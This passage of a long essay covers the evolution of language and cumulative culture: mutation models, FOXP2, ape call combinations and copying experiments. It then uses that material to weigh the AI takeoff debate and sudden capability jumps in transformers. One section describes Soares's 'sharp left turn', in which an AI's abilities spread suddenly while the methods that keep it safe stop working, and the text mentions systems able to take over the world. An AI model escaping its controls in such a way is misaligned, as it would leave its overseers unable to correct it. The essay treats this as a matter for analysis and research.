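Berwick and Chomsky also argued that Merge had to spread through the whole species before people left Africa, which left time for only one important mutation. Boeckx tested this with Bart de Boer, Bill Thompson and Andrea Ravignani in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. For the sake of argument, they accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years, and they used other evidence to set the breeding population at 10,000 to 15,000 at most. They then asked how likely a mutation of a given benefit is to arise and, once it has, to spread.

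By the model's formulas, a large mutation that doubles its carriers' number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread to everyone as a smaller one that adds 10%. It also spreads in time, because strong selection greatly shortens the process. A mutation with no benefit that happens to spread takes about $4N$ generations in a population of $N$, or at least 150,000 years for a group of 1,500 people. Smaller helpful mutations take longer than large ones, but many can spread at once, and if one dies out, a similar one will probably turn up later.

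The difference lies in how often the mutations arise. De Boer and his colleagues used a result of Orr's, that the benefits of helpful mutations should follow an exponential distribution in a species that is already well adapted. The share of helpful mutations with a benefit above $s$ is then

$$P(\text{benefit} > s) = e^{-\alpha s}$$

where $1/\alpha$ is the average benefit. Nobody has the necessary measurements for humans, so they used a small set from a virus, which put $\alpha$ between 37 and 53. They chose 30, so as not to be unfair to large mutations. The table shows what this implies.

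| Increase in offspring | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Share of those that arise and spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 96% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% |
| 30% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 800 billion |

De Boer and colleagues also simulated the whole process, adding up random successful mutations until the total benefit reached 100%. With these settings, a successful mutation adds about 6.5% on average, so reaching 100% takes about 16. Almost every simulation included at least one that added between 10% and 40%. They concluded that the most likely history has a limited number of medium-sized steps, and that the short time available is no reason to prefer a single mutation.

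Several of the model's assumptions help the one-step view. In the model, a single copy of the mutation gives the full benefit, and that benefit can come from private thought. If Merge had been useful only in conversation, the first carriers would have gained almost nothing and the mutation would have been far less likely to spread. Setting $\alpha$ at 30, below the range from the virus data, also helps because it makes large mutations more common. But viruses may be a poor guide to people. If helpful mutations in humans increased the number of offspring by 20% on average, about one in 150 would double it.

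The model's most important assumption is that small benefits add up, which Berwick and Chomsky deny for Merge. If half of Merge is useless, the 16-step route doesn't exist, and showing that such a route would have been more likely doesn't help. The model is therefore an answer to the argument from time, but not to the half-Merge argument.

A defender could also accept the model and drop the claim that the mutation had an enormous benefit. The model measures a mutation by its effect on the number of offspring, which may be quite different from its effect on the mind. The first bacteria to eat citrate in Lenski's flasks had an advantage of only a percent or two. If Merge first raised the number of offspring by 10%, it would have been unremarkable, since nearly a fifth of successful mutations have a benefit at least that large. But a mutation with such a modest early benefit might have spread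 long before anything changed in the archaeological record, which would remove the main reason for dating Merge so late.

### The rise and fall of a language gene

For a few years geneticists seemed to have found a mutation of the right kind. Simon Fisher (2025), in *Genomic Investigations of Spoken and Written Language Abilities*, describes a London family known as KE. Fifteen members across three generations had great difficulty coordinating the mouth movements of speech, along with problems in grammar and comprehension. In 2001 researchers found that all fifteen had the same change to one DNA letter in the gene *FOXP2* that their unaffected relatives lacked.

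The next year another team reported that the human *FOXP2* protein differs from that of other primates by two amino acids. In a sample of 20 people, they also found signs of a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years. In a sweep, a helpful variant spreads so quickly that it carries the neighbouring DNA with it, so the only variants nearby are new and rare. The date fitted well with the idea of a late mutation for language.

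In 2007, however, researchers found both changes in Neanderthals, whose ancestors had separated from ours long before the supposed sweep. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) then repeated the original analysis with hundreds of genomes. They used a statistic called Tajima's $D$, which is strongly negative when a stretch of DNA has unusually many rare variants. In the pooled sample, *FOXP2* scored −1.31, among the lowest 5% of comparable regions. When they analysed the two groups separately, it scored about −0.57 in Africans and −0.66 in non-Africans, and neither score was unusual.

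The apparent sweep came from mixing Africans and non-Africans in one sample. People outside Africa descend mostly from a small group that later grew, so they are genetically similar to one another. Adding a few Africans, who are more diverse, brings in many variants that are rare in the combined sample. The 2002 sample had roughly this mixture. A test for older selection was inconclusive, so *FOXP2* may still have mattered earlier in human evolution. *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions* found that one of the two human changes alters how connections between brain cells weaken in mice. The other change, which also occurs in carnivores and birds, had no such effect.

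*FOXP2* has always had functions beyond language. Fish, birds and reptiles have versions of it. It controls the activity of other genes, including in the lungs and gut, and mice with no working copy die within weeks of birth. The KE family shows that normal speech now depends on two working copies, but by Muller's logic, this is little evidence of what the gene contributed when language began.

None of this refutes Berwick and Chomsky, who regard speech as separate from Merge and had already said that *FOXP2* was only one of many genes involved. But it leaves them without a candidate mutation. De Boer and colleagues note that few mutations are present in all living people and absent from extinct humans, and that nobody has tied any of them specifically to language.

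More recent work points to many genes and an earlier date. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, studied regions of the genome that changed quickly after our lineage split from the chimpanzees' but before it split from the Neanderthals'. These regions make up less than 0.1% of the genome. In 350 children, common variants there accounted for about 4% of the differences in how well they repeated sentences, slightly more than variants in the rest of the genome did. The regions had no clear link with non-verbal intelligence. In a larger group, people with more rare variants that restored the ancestral letter in these regions were more likely to have a language disorder. However, studies of this kind rely on genetic differences between living people, so they cannot detect a mutation for Merge that everyone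 shares.

### What apes do with two calls

Studying apes can help show which parts of Merge are old. In *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,323 utterances by 53 wild chimpanzees in Ivory Coast and noted what was happening during each one. They compared the situations in which the chimpanzees used 16 two-call combinations with those in which they used the calls separately.

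Some combinations seemed to have a meaning of their own. Chimpanzees often give a "hoo" while feeding or travelling and a "pant" when approaching or playing with others, but they combined the two almost only when making their nests for the night. Other combinations narrowed the meaning of one call or added the two meanings together. Four pairs occurred in both orders, and the order made a difference in two of them. "Hoo" followed by "grunt" occurred mainly during feeding and resting, while the reverse was more common during travel or when groups met.

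The researchers inferred these meanings from the situations and didn't test how other chimpanzees understood them. An earlier study, *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees*, tested this for one combination, the alarm call followed by a bark that chimpanzees give when they meet a snake. Listeners reacted more strongly to a recording of the combination than to either call alone.

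Bonobos may go slightly further. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, report three combinations in which one call seems to modify the other, as *pumpkin* modifies *pie*. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, they made 700 recordings, noted about 300 details of each one's context, and used these details to map the calls so that those with similar uses were close together. The linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested that the combinations might instead be idioms, like *break a leg*. The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips argued that even the chemical signals of bacteria seem to meet most of the method's criteria. The researchers say they don't know what the combinations mean.

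Townsend concludes that our ancestors were already combining calls in this way at least 7 million years ago, according to the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*. But the ability may not be unique to apes. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning* describes female sooty mangabeys, which are monkeys, that use "grunt" then "twitter" while feeding but mostly the reverse order when being friendly to infants.

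Apes probably have something like the first part of Merge, joining two signals into a unit with its own meaning, and they find it useful. Nobody has shown that they can treat that unit as one item and combine it again. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues say that researchers have yet to find hierarchical structure in any animal's vocal sequences, although chimpanzees organise their tool use hierarchically. Chimpanzees string together up to eight calls, and 46 of 58 known pairs also appear inside sequences of three. Those sequences could be grouped, like the words in *small dog house*, or be plain lists. Playing the same three calls to chimpanzees with different pauses between them might help researchers tell which.

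### What is left of the one-step view

Defenders would answer that a list of calls cannot grow into language, however long it gets. Huybregts (2019), in *Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach*, argues that enlarging a finite system never makes it infinite. Similarly, a child can memorise more and more of the multiplication table without getting any closer to learning long multiplication, a method that works for numbers of any length, given enough paper.

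This is a fair point about the rule, but natural selection acts on what animals do with a rule. People lose track of a sentence after a few levels of nesting, so a grammar that allows infinite nesting would not itself have helped them have more children. An ancestor who could combine words twice before losing track could say more than one who could do it only once, and a third time would have helped again. Each improvement in memory or attention could have been useful. The rule itself might still have appeared suddenly in individuals, as a child may suddenly grasp long multiplication, but only after many genes had made their brains capable of using it.

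Merge therefore remains a possible missing component, though a smaller one than Berwick and Chomsky's book suggests. It would have completed a system whose other parts were mostly old, much as a new promoter completed the bacteria's ability to eat citrate. Although the case for a single mutation is weak, a mind that can reuse its own combinations may still differ sharply from one that can't.

Even if a single mutation produced language, it didn't transform human life quickly. Bolhuis and colleagues write that after language appeared, people invented art, built cities and reached the Moon "within a remarkably short space of time". But they date language to about 100,000 years ago, and almost nine tenths of that time had passed before anyone farmed.

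## Cultural learning, and what evolution was selecting for

People who learn slightly more from their elders have slightly more to teach their children. Over many generations, this could greatly increase what a society knows, even if its members are hardly any cleverer. That would help explain why most of the growth in human power came so long after brains reached their modern size. *It's not who you know*, a 2026 study of children, describes cumulative culture as the result of innovation, which introduces new skills, and social learning, which saves people from rediscovering them. A simple model shows how the two combine.

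### How a small change in learning can have a large effect

Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction $f$ of what the previous one knew and adds an amount $i$ of its own. If $K_t$ is what generation $t$ knows, then

$$K_{t+1} = fK_t + i$$

Knowledge stops growing when the additions only just replace the losses, so that $K = fK + i$. Solving for $K$ gives the level at which it settles:

$$K = \frac{i}{1-f}$$

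The table also shows how long a society starting with nothing takes to reach 90% of that level, assuming 25 years per generation.

| Fraction kept ($f$) | Knowledge settles at | Time to get nine tenths of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2$i$ | 80 years |
| 0.9 | 10$i$ | 550 years |
| 0.95 | 20$i$ | 1,100 years |
| 0.99 | 100$i$ | 5,700 years |

Raising $f$ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies knowledge by five, while the smaller increase from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten, because halving the share that each generation loses doubles what people know. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) cites a similar result from the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill reaches ten people on average, including its inventor, before someone fails to copy it. With a 95% chance, it reaches twenty.

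A group's knowledge can grow tenfold without a jump in anything in the individual mind. If the group's $f$ rose from 0.9 to 0.99 in a single generation, the children would learn a tenth more from their parents than their parents had learned from their grandparents, and would invent no more than before, so they would end up knowing 10.9$i$ instead of 10$i$. The rest of the tenfold increase would take thousands of years. Part of the rise in $f$ might not be mental, since larger groups, longer-lived grandparents and writing also reduce what each generation loses.

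The model treats all knowledge as equally hard to learn, which makes the effect look more sudden than it would be. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. As learning improves, different skills become easy to pass on at different points, so the number of skills that last could rise smoothly. Ngo accepted this, but thought that accurate copying matters more when some skills depend on others. I think that's right, because people who keep losing the skill of making cord will never develop nets.

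So far, each generation has added the same amount. But what people already know also helps them discover more. If this brings in an extra amount $gK_t$, the equation becomes

$$K_{t+1} = (f+g)K_t + i$$

and there is now a real threshold, where $f + g = 1$. Below it, knowledge still levels off. Above it, knowledge grows without limit for as long as the same conditions hold. This is the condition that governed the neutrons in Fermi's reactor, with $f + g$ in place of $k$.

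Suppose $g$ is 0.02. A society's knowledge levels off at 100$i$ if $f$ is 0.97, but if $f$ is 0.99 it keeps growing, eventually by 1% per generation. If two such societies start with no knowledge, they have about 63$i$ and 170$i$ after 100 generations, which isn't a dramatic difference for 2,500 years. After 1,000 generations, they have about 100$i$ and 2 million $i$.

The essay *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* describes the beginning of cultural evolution in much the same way. It treats ideas and practices as copying themselves from brain to brain, and suggests that the most interesting event since the origin of life was when they began to leave more than one copy each, on average.

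But human groups can't have been far above such a threshold for long. Stone tools became much more complex about 600,000 years, or 24,000 generations, ago. Growth of 1% per generation since then would have multiplied knowledge by a number with more than a hundred digits. Either most groups stayed very close to the threshold or below it, or something else held them back, such as small populations that lost skills when a few experts died. Scerri and Will's finding that African innovations appeared in one region or another and sometimes vanished again fits either explanation.

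### Can apes learn what they cannot invent?

The model needs no missing component if human learning differs from ape learning only in degree. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue for a sharper difference. They think apes work out nearly all their techniques for themselves, from a range of behaviours that any member of the species could invent. A young chimpanzee that watches another crack nuts may pay more attention to nuts and stones, and so be more likely to discover nut-cracking itself, but it doesn't copy the technique.

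They compare this to a version of the telephone game. In the usual game, players whisper a sentence along a line, and errors build up until it is unrecognisable. In their version, each player only taps the next on the shoulder, and a helper behind that next player whispers the original sentence to them. Everyone ends up with nearly the same sentence, so an onlooker might think the players had copied one another very carefully. But the sentence can't improve as it moves along the line, because no player passes their own version to the next.

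As evidence, Tennie and colleagues cite captive primates that worked out nut-cracking with probably nobody to copy, and 4,300-year-old chimpanzee nut-cracking tools that were used for the same purpose and in the same way as today's. They acknowledge that a technique can also stay the same because it is hard to improve. Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025), in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, extend the idea to human ancestors. They argue that early stone tools, including the first handaxes of about 1.75 million years ago, were probably simple enough for their makers to reinvent, so copying techniques became established later. This would fit the long plateau before 600,000 years ago.

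If they are right, copying is a candidate for the missing component. Apes would have an $f$ of zero for anything a single ape could not invent, while humans would have an $f$ above zero. But in the model, copying does very little when it first appears. Raising $f$ from 0 to 0.5 only doubles what a group knows, and the large gains come from later improvements in copying, when losses are already small.

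Field evidence has not settled whether apes copy. Researchers led by Kathelijne Koops gave nuts and stones to wild chimpanzees that didn't crack nuts, and in more than a year none learned to. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees can't invent nut-cracking and must learn it from others. Tennie and Call (2024), in *Refocusing the Debate*, reply that these chimpanzees showed no interest in eating the nuts.

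A more controlled experiment avoided this problem by using peanuts, which the animals clearly wanted. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole, and let the drawer close. The 66 chimpanzees had about 75 balls per machine and three months to try. Each group once broke the lid off and took the peanuts, but no chimpanzee worked the drawer. The machines stayed in place for another eight months, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

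The researchers next trained one female in each group, for about twenty minutes a day over eight days, and let the others watch. Within two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees had learned the trick. One, Rachel, succeeded after seeing it nine times and went on to do it 926 times, while another, Renate, saw it 406 times and never managed it. A statistical analysis showed that watching had helped, but the estimate of its share of the learning ranged from 18.5% to 100%. The chimpanzees may have copied the whole sequence, or they may have learned only that the balls and the drawer mattered and worked out the rest. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave this open, so the result weakens Tennie's view without refuting it.

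*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), published the same day, reported a similar result in an animal with a far smaller brain. The researchers built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar solution. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the bees trained as demonstrators would push the blue tab only if they at first found sugar under it too. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator, without a reward for the first step.

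The details suggest that the bees could learn without understanding or imitating anything. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, and none of the five bees paired with them learned. Others squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, and five of the ten bees paired with them succeeded. A bee that walked close behind a squeezing demonstrator made the same movement itself.

Bumblebees also show that the ability to learn from others can achieve little on its own. In temperate regions, their colonies usually last a single year. Only young queens survive, and they may have had little chance to learn from experienced workers, so almost nothing learned in one colony carries over to the next. In the model, their $f$ is close to zero however well they learn.

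Neither experiment measured how much a group retains from one generation to the next, so neither gives a value of $f$ for apes or bees. But they make it less likely that only humans can learn a skill they couldn't have invented. People often depend on this ability even for simple things. According to *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, none of 40 four-year-olds asked to build something tall thought of making a tripod, but children of that age could make one after an adult showed them how.

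Humans do seem to copy more closely than chimpanzees. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (2025) says that people reproduce the details of an action even when the reasons are hard to see, while chimpanzees mostly notice what a tool does and find their own way of using it. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* (2017) cites experiments and mathematical models suggesting that accurate copying is crucial for culture to accumulate. But Edwin van Leeuwen, who led the chimpanzee experiment, suspects that something else mainly explains the difference between human and chimpanzee cultures. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics*, he says that his is "only one study" and that humans are much more inclined to learn from one another.

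### Why cumulative culture is rare

If better copying can bring such large gains, it is odd that only one living species has gained much from it. In 1996 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson suggested that the ability to copy complicated skills benefits an animal only if there are complicated skills to copy, and that those accumulate only when many animals can copy them. The first animals with the ability would therefore have to grow and maintain extra brain tissue but would get little in return.

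In the model, if everyone in a group keeps half of what the previous generation knew, the group's knowledge settles at 2$i$. A single individual in that group who could keep 99% would know about 3$i$. In a society that already knew 100$i$, the same individual would know 100$i$, while one who kept only half would know 51$i$. The ability to keep 99% is therefore worth about 1$i$ to the first animal to have it, but 49$i$ to an animal born into a society of good learners.

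Natural selection might therefore never favour the ability while it is rare, even though it would favour it strongly once it was common. Boyd and Richerson suggested that the ability first spread for another reason, such as helping individuals understand what others were thinking. The last step in the evolution of citrate use similarly relied on enzymes that had earlier uses. Copying may also have been slightly useful from the start. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that an animal gains by copying even a skill it could have invented itself, because it gets the food sooner. If so, the barrier is lower than in the model, though it probably still exists.

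### Evolution was not selecting for technology

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used a similar idea to argue against a sudden takeoff. He accepted that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees in a short time, but denied that this is evidence of a threshold in intelligence. He argued that natural selection wasn't shaping chimpanzees to make tools, do science or accumulate culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all three, but that selection had not favored. Once these abilities began to affect survival, selection produced the changes quickly.

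He added that human intelligence is enormously useful to groups, but selection works mainly on individuals, who "barely benefit at all from passing knowledge on". Boyd and Richerson's problem adds to the difficulty, because at first even the learners gain little.

AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for ways to make their systems more useful. If a simple change would make a weak system much more useful, they should find it while the system is still weak. Usefulness should then rise fairly smoothly, although features that nobody is trying to improve may still jump. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be fast by most people's standards. He expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

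The argument has two main premises. The first is that selection failed to produce some simple changes because it was favouring other things, and the second is that AI developers won't overlook comparable changes. Citrate use shows that selection can fail in this way, since it took 15 years to evolve in Lenski's experiment but only weeks under strong selection for it. A biologist who knew only Lenski's experiment could easily have overestimated how hard it was for citrate use to evolve.

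### Ngo's challenge and Shah's defence

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions both premises. Ngo considered three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture, and gave a rough probability that each is the most important. He put 45% on Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't directly favour cultural skills. He put 40% on the possibility that such skills aren't much use to an animal until its memory, reasoning and social abilities are close to human level, and 15% on the possibility that the skills are too complex to evolve before then.

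If culture only becomes possible or useful near the human level, selecting for it earlier wouldn't have made progress much smoother. AI developers who aim directly at usefulness might hit the same sudden rise. Lewis and Laland's result somewhat supports this, because better memory and attention reduce copying errors, and the benefits rise steeply once errors are rare. But in their model those benefits go to later generations, so they don't by themselves make a machine suddenly more capable.

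Ngo's argument against the other premise is more successful. People also overlook simple and powerful ideas. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits, in 1969. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. If an idea arrives late, developers may have far more computing power to use with it, which would make the jump larger. Developers also can't always train a system on what they want. They may train it on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other abilities follow, which would put them in a position similar to evolution's.

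Ngo gave a probability of 50% that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% that people will continually pursue all such changes to AI. One reader observed that if Christiano's argument needs both, it has only about a 15% chance of being right. Ngo replied that he had made only a small update toward a very fast takeoff, because it is easy to be discussing the wrong question four levels down in an argument. Others pointed out that if simple changes could improve chimpanzees this much, that could equally support a fast takeoff, since it would show that small changes can have large effects. The reader's 15% therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

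Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that Ngo had misread Christiano. Shah said the argument is that evolution was selecting for something other than usefulness, not that evolution was a poor designer and humans are good ones. On that argument, even developers as blind as evolution would make smooth progress in usefulness if they kept the most useful systems and discarded the rest.

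He gave the example of a physicist who needs abstract algebra for a project and learns it unusually quickly, thanks to years of related mathematics. A test of algebra alone would show a sudden jump, even though the physicist's progress in physics was steady. It would be strange to blame the jump on an oversight, because the physicist hadn't been trying to learn algebra until then.

Shah's reply addresses the objection that Christiano's argument needs brilliant developers, but not the objection that developers may select for the wrong thing, at least during training. They can still compare finished systems by how useful they are. The reply also assumes that usefulness improves in small steps when someone selects for it. Ngo proposed a thought experiment about this assumption, in which breeders choose, generation after generation, the monkeys that make the most progress toward a technological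 civilisation. Shah thought this progress would be much smoother than it was in human evolution, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way, and nobody has an experiment that could settle the question.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021, in a written exchange that he and Christiano later published. He didn't dispute that evolution was selecting for other things, and he agreed that humans "just wandered into" general intelligence and that the path should look at least somewhat different for developers who aim at it. But he denied that this explains away the jump. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals can also design nuclear reactors. He argued that, however such brains evolved, their existence shows that a small change to a mind can open up many new fields at once, and that AI developers may also find such a change.

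Yudkowsky therefore objected to Christiano's inference. He said Christiano had given a reason why AI progress might differ from human evolution, and had then simply assumed that AI progress would be smooth. This criticism is fair, because explaining why evolution didn't select for a trait doesn't show what would have happened if it had.

Yudkowsky's reading of the evidence is less convincing. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but not 10% of the human effect on the world. For example, they have not built spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. But people 50,000 years ago had essentially all of the brain tech, and they didn't build spaceships either. He acknowledged that nuclear reactors also required new ways of thinking, which people invented later without further brain evolution.

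He also assumed that natural selection can have added only a modest number of genes since the split from chimpanzees. But many genetic changes can occur without adding many genes, and there was time for a great many. The evidence does support his more cautious claim that some series of modest changes to an ape eventually led to minds able to learn nuclear physics.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how early generality would appear. Christiano argued that if the ability to learn anything is so valuable, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it as soon as they can, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true". But a company can give a promising program a hundred times as much computing power, whereas evolution can't suddenly make a brain a hundred times larger. A weak general system might therefore not stay weak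 for long.

Christiano answered that people will build the first version of a technology somewhat before it matters much, and then improve it with each doubling of computing power or year of research. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and much faster programming well before any system could take over the world. He also expected companies to be spending so heavily by then that few cheap improvements would be left. These are predictions about AI companies, so they can't be tested against the history of apes.

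### Why the other species were left behind

In 2008 Hanson had objected to a different part of the inference. Other species couldn't acquire the improvements in human ancestors' brains, because genes rarely pass between species, and chimpanzees could borrow little of their language or toolmaking. The lineage that made the first advances therefore kept nearly all the benefit, and its lead grew with each new advance. By contrast, when some people invented farming or steam engines, their neighbours could copy them.

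Hanson's point weakens any attempt to infer the size of an innovation from the width of the gap that followed. A lineage that shares nothing with others can get far ahead through many small improvements. By the same reasoning, one AI project is less likely to leave all the others behind, since companies hire one another's staff and study one another's products. But secrecy could limit this sharing, and the objection doesn't rule out a sudden advance by the whole field.

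AI Impacts questions whether evolution produced a jump in what it was selecting for. Natural selection was favouring the ability to survive and get along with others in the short term, and it isn't obvious that early humans were much better at this than their relatives. The small breeding population in de Boer and his colleagues' model of language evolution suggests much the same. Humans now outnumber chimpanzees by tens of thousands to one, but most of the growth in human numbers came after farming began. The objection holds for early humans, and it supports Christiano's claim that the dramatic change was in something selection wasn't directly favouring.

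### Was culture a one-time gain?

Quintin Pope disputes the comparison between human evolution and AI more directly in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Soares used human evolution as an example, but Pope argues that the human jump came from a change in how knowledge passes between generations, and that AI has no similar change ahead of it.

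He compares what animals learn during their lives with what evolution changes in their genes. Each generation of animals collectively learns a great deal, over many billions of small steps, but all of it is lost when they die. Only their genes carry anything forward, and these change very slightly. Humans pass on part of what they learn, so a vast amount of learning that was once lost began to accumulate. AI developers already save their programs, data and trained systems, and train new systems on what people have written, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate.

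The experiments with chimpanzees and bees show that Pope overstates the contrast, because other animals don't lose everything they learn. His main point still holds, since a group that keeps very little is almost as badly off as one that keeps nothing. He gives a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the particular change that made humans powerful.

It is less certain whether that change can happen only once. In the model, halving the losses doubles what a society knows at every stage, and AI developers still lose a good deal of knowledge. For example, much of what a system works out while helping one user never reaches its successors. Machines can also copy skills directly from one mind to another, which Yudkowsky noted that people can't do.

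*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* also argues that culture is a second evolutionary process, not just a wider channel between generations. This process runs faster than genetic evolution, works across many brains at once and continues after any of them dies. It led to the use of fire, symbolic communication and trade, none of which would have come from saving everything a single ape learned. If this description is better, the closest equivalent in AI would be large numbers of systems that build on one another's discoveries without waiting for people to pass them on.

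## Sudden gains in AI systems

Researchers can't rerun human evolution without a particular mutation, but they can run similar experiments on AI systems. They can save copies of a system throughout training, remove a part, or train the system hundreds of times from different random starting points. These experiments are the most direct test of whether adding one component can produce a large jump, though AI systems are very different from evolved brains.

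Most of the evidence comes from language models, programs that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model contains millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them gradually so that the model gives the correct next token a higher probability, and the remaining error is called the loss. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer consists of layers, each with attention heads that pick out earlier tokens and carry information forward from them.

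### A circuit that forms abruptly

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and looked for induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in a text. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in the text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely when "Mrs" appears again. This takes two attention heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer labels each token with the token before it, and a head in a later layer uses those labels to find what followed "Mrs" before. The mechanism also works on random sequences the model has never seen, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases.

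In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1% or 2% of the total for a large model. In the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Before the change, they typically assigned the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability 500 tokens into a text as they did 50 tokens in. Afterwards, the ratio was about 1.5. It rose about as much in large models as in small ones, and further training didn't increase it.

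One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they never became good at in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the token before each one, one-layer models became good at it and deeper models did so earlier. In small models made only of attention heads, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers didn't run this test on their largest models. They relied instead on timing, with only 15 snapshots of training, and acknowledged that a broader change, such as learning to combine layers at all, might have caused both the induction heads and the better in-context learning.

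An induction head is a good small-scale example of a missing component that produces a sudden gain. Its parts seem to have had earlier uses, though, as with citrate use in bacteria. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that in small transformers learning an artificial task, heads in the first layer were already reducing the loss before the jump, perhaps by a cruder method. By the end of training, these heads had almost stopped reducing the loss directly.

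There may not even have been a last part. Suppose that performance is the product of two parts, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and that training improves each part in proportion to how much performance would benefit:

$$\frac{dq_1}{dt} = q_2, \qquad \frac{dq_2}{dt} = q_1$$

If both parts start at 0.01 and grow at the same constant percentage rate, performance stays below 0.1 for the first three quarters of the time it takes to reach 1, then makes nine tenths of its gain in the last quarter. A network starts from random numbers, so it usually has a trace of each part already, and slow growth in both can look like the sudden arrival of one.

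### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Other jumps appear when researchers compare small models with larger ones. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 to call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, answers are no better than random guesses until models reach a certain size, and then they are much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples.

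In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps might come from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model is equally likely to get each one right, and it passes only if it gets all ten right.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

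If a model improves from 8 to 9.9 correct steps out of ten, a count of its passes would show it going from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general case as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a cut-off. This is the same as Wright's model of guinea pig toes, in which the continuous score is called liability.

The argument makes such jumps less mysterious, since anyone who had tracked accuracy on each step could have predicted them, but the jumps still matter. A single false step invalidates a proof, so a user who needs all ten steps to be right will find the model useless when its accuracy per step is 0.5 and reliable when it is 0.99.

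Some jumps remain even with a continuous score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear only once a model's loss on its training text falls below a threshold, regardless of how they scored the answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous measures smooth out only some of the jumps.

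In the most informative experiment, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained many models of each size from different random starting points. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that couldn't. The groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the split wasn't an artifact of pass-or-fail scoring.

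But the share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained just one model at each size, as is normal with expensive models, might see a sharp jump at the first size where a run happened to succeed. There was also a true minimum of three layers, below which models never succeeded. A successful group appeared suddenly at three layers, but most runs needed a larger model.

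Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the last layer of each with random numbers, and retrained them on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at least about as well as guessing. The copies in the low group failed because they didn't give valid answers to multiple-choice questions at all. The component they lacked was mostly the answer format rather than the knowledge needed to choose well.

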